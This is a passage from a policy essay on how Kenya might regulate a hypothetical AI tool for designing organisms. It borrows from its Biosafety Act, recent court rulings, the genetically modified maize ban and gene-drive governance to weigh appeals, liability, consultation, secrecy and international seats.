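The Biosafety Authority can reject an application for a modified organism, giving its reasons, between 90 and 150 days after receiving it. Applicants can appeal to a board of a senior lawyer and four scientists, and then to the High Court. The right of appeal covers "any person" aggrieved by a decision, so an opponent could probably challenge an approval too.

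No Kenyan body has a comparable power over the AI system. Blocking the website would be the crudest remedy, but in July 2026 the High Court struck down a rule that let a state committee block websites without a judge's approval. HapaKenya's *High Court declares 2 sections of the Cybercrimes Amendment Act as unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court found too few safeguards against censorship. The ruling protects Kenyans from their own government, but it also means that a regulator would need a clear law and a judge's approval to block the site.

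Activists have asked the courts directly to halt AI deployment. Nairobi Leo's *Court Issues Fresh Orders Affecting AI Use in Kenya* (2026) reports that in February a judge in Kerugoya refused to stop the state from deploying AI systems before he had heard its side, and that he considered the request too broad. A petition against one named product would be easier to grant.

Even a lawful ban might not keep the tool out, since users could reach it through a foreign connection or download a similar open model. Kenya would do better to control things a laboratory cannot easily get elsewhere. The National Research Fund, which manages research grants (International Science Council, 2026), could refuse to fund work that uses a design tool nobody has evaluated. The Biosafety Authority could ask every applicant which software was used to design the organism.

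Kenya has little to bargain with on its own. Indonesia could withhold a virus that vaccine makers needed, but an AI company that lost its Kenyan customers would lose little. The company could also refuse to sell to Kenya. If developers reserve their strongest models for trusted laboratories, somebody has to vouch for a laboratory in Kisumu. A regulator with the staff to do this would gain access for Kenyan scientists as well as protection for their neighbours.

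### Who answers for the decision

Under the Biosafety Act, the Authority must keep a register of applications, risk assessments and decisions, and anyone can buy copies of the non-confidential material. Its members are not personally liable for decisions made in good faith, but the Authority may have to compensate people it harms. Its nine-member board consists of a scientist as chair, four senior officials, two experts, a finance specialist and the chief executive, with no place reserved for farmers, consumers or laboratory staff.

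It is much less clear whom to blame for the AI system. The company is abroad, the ministry has only a draft policy, and the future of the government department responsible for science is in doubt. In November 2026 the High Court ruled that the president had created it and six other departments without proper consultation. The government has six months to repeat the process. The Speaker of the National Assembly argued that Parliament had invited public comments on the officials who would run the departments, but the judge held that this did not replace consultation on whether to create them ("One cannot substitute for the other," as quoted by allAfrica). The same reasoning would apply if Kenyans could comment on who should supervise an AI tool only after ministers had agreed to admit it.

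The courts have been the most effective check so far. In May 2026 the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional group, went to court hours before a quarantine centre for Americans exposed to Ebola was due to open at Laikipia Air Base. Nobody had consulted local residents. On 26 November the High Court found that the health secretary had breached the constitution. It gave the government 45 days to publish the agreement with the United States, the approvals and the biosafety assessments, and froze work until then, according to Pulse Kenya's *High Court halts operations at Laikipia Ebola Quarantine facility* (2026). However, courts can act only when someone has the money and skill to sue.

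Most of the gaps could be closed by extending rules that Kenya already has.

| Question | What Kenya has | A change that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who has authority? | A regulator for modified organisms | Give it a legal role in approving biological design software, shared with the technology ministry |
| Who can test? | Scientists who can assess organisms | Make access for approved evaluators a condition of sale |
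| Who must report? | A 24-hour duty on state agencies | Extend it to laboratories and software companies, and name one office to receive reports |
| Who consults? | Written comments, mostly by literate people with time | Hold local hearings and radio discussions in Kiswahili and other local languages |
| Who can refuse? | Power to reject an organism, with reasons | Allow the regulator to suspend a product, subject to a deadline and a judge |
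| Who answers? | A regulator that can owe compensation | Require the company to appoint a representative whom Kenyans can sue |

All of this would cost money, and the current budget does not fund it. A law that gave the Authority six new duties but no staff to carry them out would leave Kenya about where it is now.

### Better knowledge, delay and dangerous detail

One argument for including more people is that they know things experts do not. Rock and colleagues want scientists to develop crops together with African farmers, partly because developers of earlier modified crops did not adequately check how the seed would fit existing farms. A farmer could have pointed out the cost of fertiliser before anyone worked on the seed for ten years. The argument works best for questions about use, since a farmers' jury could not help judge whether a designed protein is toxic.

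Consultation takes time, and delays can lead to deaths. In December 2025 Kenya's High Court blocked a health agreement with the United States over constitutional concerns. The Court of Appeal lifted the block in October 2026 while the case continued. Its judges, quoted by allAfrica, reasoned that patients who depended on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria "risk being negatively and irredeemably impacted". Most people would agree that a procedural fault should not cut off someone's HIV drugs.

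But leaving people out also causes delay. The Laikipia centre was ready to open in May but was still closed in November because ministers had skipped a step that the constitution required. The best protection is a fixed timetable, such as the Act's 150-day limit, and a rule that essential treatment continues in the meantime. Patients are rarely waiting for an AI design tool on its first day, so a delay of a few months is usually acceptable.

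Wider participation could also spread dangerous knowledge. A public hearing about whether an AI system can enhance a pathogen might reveal which pathogen to ask for. The Biosafety Act handles this badly because it lets applicants request confidentiality, which suits trade secrets, but has no separate rule for withholding a dangerous method that the applicant is willing to publish. As the Act is worded, anyone could get a copy of the method by paying the fee.

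This is a reason to decide separately what evaluators and the public should see. A few vetted evaluators, some of them Kenyan, could see the full test results. The public could learn how serious the danger was, what the company had done about it and who would pay for harm. Citizens need those facts to decide whether to accept a risk, and they are of little use to an attacker. But the public would have to trust the evaluators' summary, which is another reason to have Kenyans among them.

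### Fairness, vetoes and unrepresentative governments

The moral argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, even if they add no new information. A laboratory's neighbours are entitled to be asked about a virus stored next door, just as a patient is entitled to be asked about an operation that the surgeon understands better.

But if everyone at risk can say no, a minority can stop something that most people need. Kenya's ban on importing genetically modified food is the strongest local example. The cabinet imposed it in 2012, after a French team reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The journal later retracted the paper. The government lifted the ban in 2022, during a drought. Opponents sued, and in 2025 the Court of Appeal stopped imports again while it considered a case by the Kenyan Peasants League.

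Another drought then ruined the 2026 harvest. Wandile Sihlobo, a South African agricultural economist, wrote that Kenya might need to import about two million tonnes of maize, half of what it uses in a year. In allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026), he urged the government to let in modified grain. Kenyans mostly eat white maize, and South Africa, a leading exporter of it, grows mainly modified varieties. Sihlobo works for a South African farm business association whose members would profit, but the shortage was real. Poor families paying more for flour had no better chance of being heard in the court case than farmers worried about seed.

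So a right to refuse should have some limits. A refusal could expire unless the regulator renewed it with new reasons, and an emergency could trigger a review. India's moratorium and Kenya's ban both lasted for years without an agreed test for ending them. Such limits are harder to justify for a release that nobody can reverse, such as a gene drive, than for a shipment of maize, because a country that wrongly refuses one shipment can accept the next.

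Governments may also fail to represent the people at risk. Kenya's ministers negotiated the quarantine centre in secret, so giving them a bigger role in an international body would not have helped the people of Laikipia. Burkina Faso's military government stopped a mosquito project that a village had agreed to. Citizens therefore need rights they can use against their own officials, in addition to their state's inclusion in international decisions. Kenyans have some of these rights, because independent judges can order a minister to publish a contract. In a country without such courts, a stronger veto for the government might not make its people safer. Excluding that country would not help them either, because other governments would then decide for them and have even less reason to listen to them.

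### Compliance and token seats

People are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, which is the practical argument for inclusion. A company or funder can restrict a design tool in one country, but a laboratory elsewhere may use an open copy. If Kenyan scientists had helped to choose which designs were too dangerous, they would have more reason to reject those designs and to warn others about a colleague who used them.

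This is the least proven of the three arguments. Biotechnology companies in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and American biologists with NIH grants obeyed rules that most of them had not helped write, which suggests that money and permits produce compliance more reliably than a place on the drafting committee does. Kenya's experience suggests a narrower benefit, that consulting people beforehand makes it harder for them to persuade a judge to stop the project later.

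A country may also be given a seat in discussions but little influence over the decision. Brown and colleagues describe an exercise at a 2016 workshop in North Carolina, where 65 professionals discussed who should govern gene drives. For three imaginary releases, they placed each affected group on a grid according to its interest in the decision and its influence over it. The exercise showed how entrenched the differences in power were and how hard it would be to give influence to people with a lot to gain or lose. A Kenyan official invited to discuss an AI company's test results would likewise have little influence if the company had chosen the tests and could ignore the official's advice.

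Kenya can check whether its seats at international meetings are useful by publishing what its officials asked for at each meeting and what changed as a result. For the imaginary design tool, a useful seat would give Kenya the test results before the product went on sale, the chance to add a test, and the power to suspend sales if the company refused to run it. If Kenya received only the finished report, it would know more than it does today, but the company would still decide which tests to run and whether to sell the tool.
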